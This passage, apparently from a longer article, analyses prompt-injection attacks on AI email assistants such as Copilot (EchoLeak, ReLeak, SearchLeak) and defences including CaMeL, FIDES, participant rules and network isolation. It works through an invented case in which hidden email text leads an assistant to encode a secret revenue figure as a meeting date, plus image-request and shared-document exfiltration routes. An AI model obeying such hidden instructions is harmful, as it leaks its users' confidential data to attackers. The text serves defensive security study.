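Checking incoming mail is hard for a different reason. Carla's own manager might ask for Project X's revenue in the same words Boris used. Bhatt and colleagues argue that an honest request differs from an attack in who is asking, which a program can't learn from the wording.

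A date can't hold much information, but many secrets are short enough to fit in one. Boris could learn whether the China desk will close by seeing whether the reply proposes the morning or the afternoon. Bhatt and colleagues report no success rate for the attack. It could fail if the search missed the revenue figure or the model ignored the hidden text, but Boris can send another email next week.

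### Detection and approval

Microsoft tries to detect hidden instructions before Copilot acts on them, but EchoLeak and all three ReLeak attacks got past its detection. Other methods remove suspicious text, mark each passage with its source, or train the model to ignore instructions in documents. All of these methods lower an attacker's chance of success, but none reduces it to zero. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) reports that OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, consistently got around GPT-5.5's defences.

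Detection is still worth having because it is cheap and stops careless attempts. But an attacker who buys the same product can test emails against it until one gets through, so the office also needs a defence that works when detection fails.

Many assistants ask for approval before they send a message or change a file. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) warns that these requests lead to confirmation fatigue, where people approve them without reading them. In the 7 May attack, Carla would approve the message even if she read it carefully.

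### Keeping the plan away from untrusted text

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues published in 2025, aims to limit what hidden instructions can do even if nobody detects them. It uses two models, as Willison proposed in 2023. The planning model can use tools such as search and email but never reads untrusted text. It writes a short program to carry out Carla's request. The *quarantined* model reads the untrusted text but has no tools.

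Suppose Carla asks the assistant to send Boris the address in Amira's last email. The planning model writes a program that finds the email, has the quarantined model extract the address, and sends the result to Boris. Hidden text in the email might make the quarantined model return a wrong address, but the text can't add a step that searches for the restructuring plan.

This protection makes some ordinary tasks impossible. If Carla asks the assistant to do everything on a list Amira emailed her, the planning model would have to read the list to write the program, and CaMeL doesn't allow that. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) points out that a plan in CaMeL can't depend on what the tools return.

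CaMeL also checks each use of a tool against rules about where the data came from. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends CaMeL to organisations that can't retrain the models they use, since the checks run outside the model. But it objects that CaMeL writes its plans in a form of Python, which makes it hard to prove in advance where information will go.

Bhatt and colleagues at Microsoft say the 7 May attack would still succeed against CaMeL. Carla's request already calls for a search and a reply, so Boris doesn't need to add a step. He only has to influence what the assistant searches for and what the quarantined model writes. They also say an attacker can defeat CaMeL's rules by disguising the data.

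A fixed plan is not enough on its own. Whether a check catches disguised data depends on its rule. A rule that searches the reply for revenue figures would miss "7th May", but one that tracks sources would catch it, because the reply comes partly from a document that Boris may not read, whatever words it uses. This works only if somebody has written such a rule and the program applies it when Carla presses Send.

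The CaMeL paper says that the system does not completely solve prompt injection. People have to write and update the security rules, and users may tire of approving exceptions. CaMeL also does not try to prevent an email from distorting a summary when the data still goes where the user intended.

### Labels that follow the data

A Microsoft system named FIDES keeps a record of sources by attaching a label to every piece of data. Costa and colleagues, who built it, use labels with two parts: whether the data is trusted, and who may read it. When the system combines two pieces of data, it trusts the result only if it trusted both, and only people who may read both may read the result. For the 7 May email, this gives:

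| Text | Trusted? | Who may read it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Boris's email | No | Boris, Carla |
| Revenue report | Yes | Carla |
| Draft reply, based on both | No | Carla |

In set notation, the readers of the draft are {Boris, Carla} ∩ {Carla} = {Carla}. The draft contains only a pleasantry and a date, but its label still excludes Boris.

Before the assistant uses a tool that could do harm, a separate program checks the labels. It lets the assistant send data if either of these statements is true:

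- No untrusted text influenced the decision to send it.
- Every recipient may read the data.

The 7 May reply fails on both counts, so the program blocks it or asks Carla. She can still share a secret on purpose. If she herself had asked the assistant to send Boris the revenue figure, with no untrusted text in the context, the program would have allowed it.

Like CaMeL, FIDES can keep untrusted text from the planning model. It can also let the model read the text and then restrict the model more tightly. The second option makes more tasks possible, including some that depend on what an email says. With suitable rules, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks.

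FIDES also completed 8% more of the tasks than a simple assistant under the same rules when both used OpenAI's GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1. But according to Kolluri and colleagues, defences of this kind have lowered completion rates by up to 30% compared with an assistant that has no such rules. They consider that comparison unfair because it assumes a person would approve every risky action the unprotected assistant takes.

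Their own system, Prudentia, extends FIDES with a planning model that is given the rules and plans steps to avoid breaking them. It needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals in AgentDojo. It can also ask Carla to vouch for a whole email, so a list of ten tasks needs one approval instead of ten. This is risky if the email contains text she can't see, because once she vouches for Boris's message, the program treats his hidden request as trusted. The program should at least show her all the text that the model will read.

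Labels can miss information that the assistant's choices reveal. Suppose the assistant already has two harmless replies, one proposing Tuesday and one proposing Thursday, and it picks Tuesday if revenue is above $5 million and Thursday if not. Neither reply contains anything from the revenue report, but someone who knows the rule can tell from the reply whether revenue is above $5 million. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) says that FIDES's guarantee doesn't cover such leaks.

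*SPA* (2026) deals with this by including in each label the information that determined which step the program took, so Boris would not be allowed to see either reply. It also tracks labels across requests and checks what the assistant displays. An image request like the one in EchoLeak happens when the answer appears on the screen, so a system that checks only emails and files could miss it.

Someone also has to supply the labels. *APPA* (2026) describes a system that works when some tools have no labels. It keeps a list of sources whose restrictions it doesn't know, and allows only actions that would also be allowed with full labels.

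Cautious labels can make an assistant frustrating to use. If Carla discusses the restructuring plan and then asks for a summary of the handbook in the same conversation, the system may treat the summary as secret too. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes deciding how finely to label a model's context as an open challenge, because any part of the context may influence any sentence the model writes.

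All these designs would have had trouble stopping SearchLeak. Kolluri and colleagues state that their system, like FIDES and other earlier systems, assumes the user is trustworthy. Copilot received the attacker's text as though the user had typed it, so these systems would probably have labeled the request as trusted and released the data. To prevent this, the search page would have to label text from a link as untrusted.

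### Checking every participant

Bhatt and colleagues want to check permissions before the text reaches the model. The assistant could retrieve a document only if every participant, meaning anyone who supplies input or receives output, is allowed to read it.

When Carla replies to Boris, the revenue report fails this test and stays out of the model's context, so the model can't disguise the revenue figure as a date or make any choice that depends on it. The program doesn't need to detect the hidden request, because it would also withhold the report if Boris's request were honest.

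The rule gives these results for the four documents in the invented office:

| Carla is writing to | Documents the assistant may use |
| --- | --- |
| Nobody else | All four |
| Amira | Handbook, Iraq report |
| Boris | Handbook, China source report |
| Amira and Boris | Handbook |
| An outside supplier | None |

If the assistant only drafts messages, it may ask Carla for consent to use a document that fails the test, but if it also sends messages on its own, it must leave the document out. The rule also applies to trained models, which every participant must be allowed to use under the all-documents rule. A reply to someone outside the organisation would need a general public model.

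### What the participant rule costs

The table shows how quickly the number of documents the assistant can use falls as people join a conversation. If each of five recipients may read 80% of the useful documents, and their permissions are independent, only 0.8^5, or about 33%, of those documents are open to all five. Colleagues on the same project will share access to more than that. But much of what makes an email assistant useful is in Carla's correspondence with other people, which the person she is writing to usually can't read. Bhatt and colleagues don't measure how much worse the assistant's replies become.

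Consent requests can recover some of the loss. A request such as "This reply uses the Project X revenue report, which Boris can't open" would also give Carla the warning that was missing from the draft. But most requests will be harmless. If she receives ten a day and one in 1,000 comes from an attack, she will see an attack about once every 100 working days, and by then she may be approving requests out of habit. The office could allow consent only for ordinary files and always exclude the most sensitive ones.

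The rule also depends on accurate ACLs, so it doesn't protect against oversharing. If Boris's name is on the revenue report's ACL by mistake, the assistant will use the report in a reply to him. If an ACL is too strict, the assistant can't use a helpful document. Bhatt and colleagues say that organisations must find and correct wrong ACLs, but they leave the methods to future work.

It can also be hard to identify the participants. In EchoLeak and ReLeak, the victim asked Copilot a question and expected to be the only person to see the answer. If only the intended recipients of the output are participants under the rule, the victim is the sole participant, and the assistant may use all of the victim's documents. An image request could then carry their contents to the attacker.

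If the rule also counted the sender of every email the assistant retrieved, a message from a stranger would block all internal documents. That would stop the theft, but Carla could no longer ask for a summary that combined her inbox with the office's files. In SearchLeak, the system didn't even detect that somebody else had written the request.

The participant rule therefore works best when the recipients are known, as in a reply or a shared document. When Carla works alone, the office still has to close the outbound channels she can't see. Labels probably suit this case better, because they let the assistant use a secret to answer her but block attempts to send it elsewhere.

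### What changes on an isolated network

An isolated network blocks the outbound channels described in all three Copilot disclosures. Image requests to an attacker's server fail, and so does code that tries to contact it. This protection doesn't depend on anyone detecting hidden text.

The isolation has to cover every service the assistant can reach. In EchoLeak, SearchLeak and two of the ReLeak attacks, a trusted Microsoft service made the outside request. A private network with an approved link to one outside service could have the same weakness. *Operationalizing CaMeL* gives the example of a restricted system that still permits email, so hidden instructions can make the assistant send secrets in a message that looks normal. The failed block in ReLeak is also a reason to test a network's restrictions instead of trusting its documentation.

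An outsider could still mislead the assistant through a file that somebody carries in, but would need another way to collect any secrets.

A hostile insider doesn't have that problem. Bhatt and colleagues describe a version of their attack that uses a shared document. Suppose Boris is writing a report with Carla and hides a request in it. When Carla asks the assistant to improve the text, it draws on the restructuring plan, which she may read, and works the closing date into a plausible sentence. Boris reads the date when he opens the report the next morning. The data never leaves the building, and each program opens only files that its user may open.

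Under the participant rule, the assistant would check who can read the report before using the plan, and would leave the plan out because Boris is one of the readers. Adding readers later brings back the same danger. If Carla works on a private draft and gives Boris access a week later, the draft may already contain a sentence based on the plan. The system would have to record the draft's sources and check them again before giving him access.
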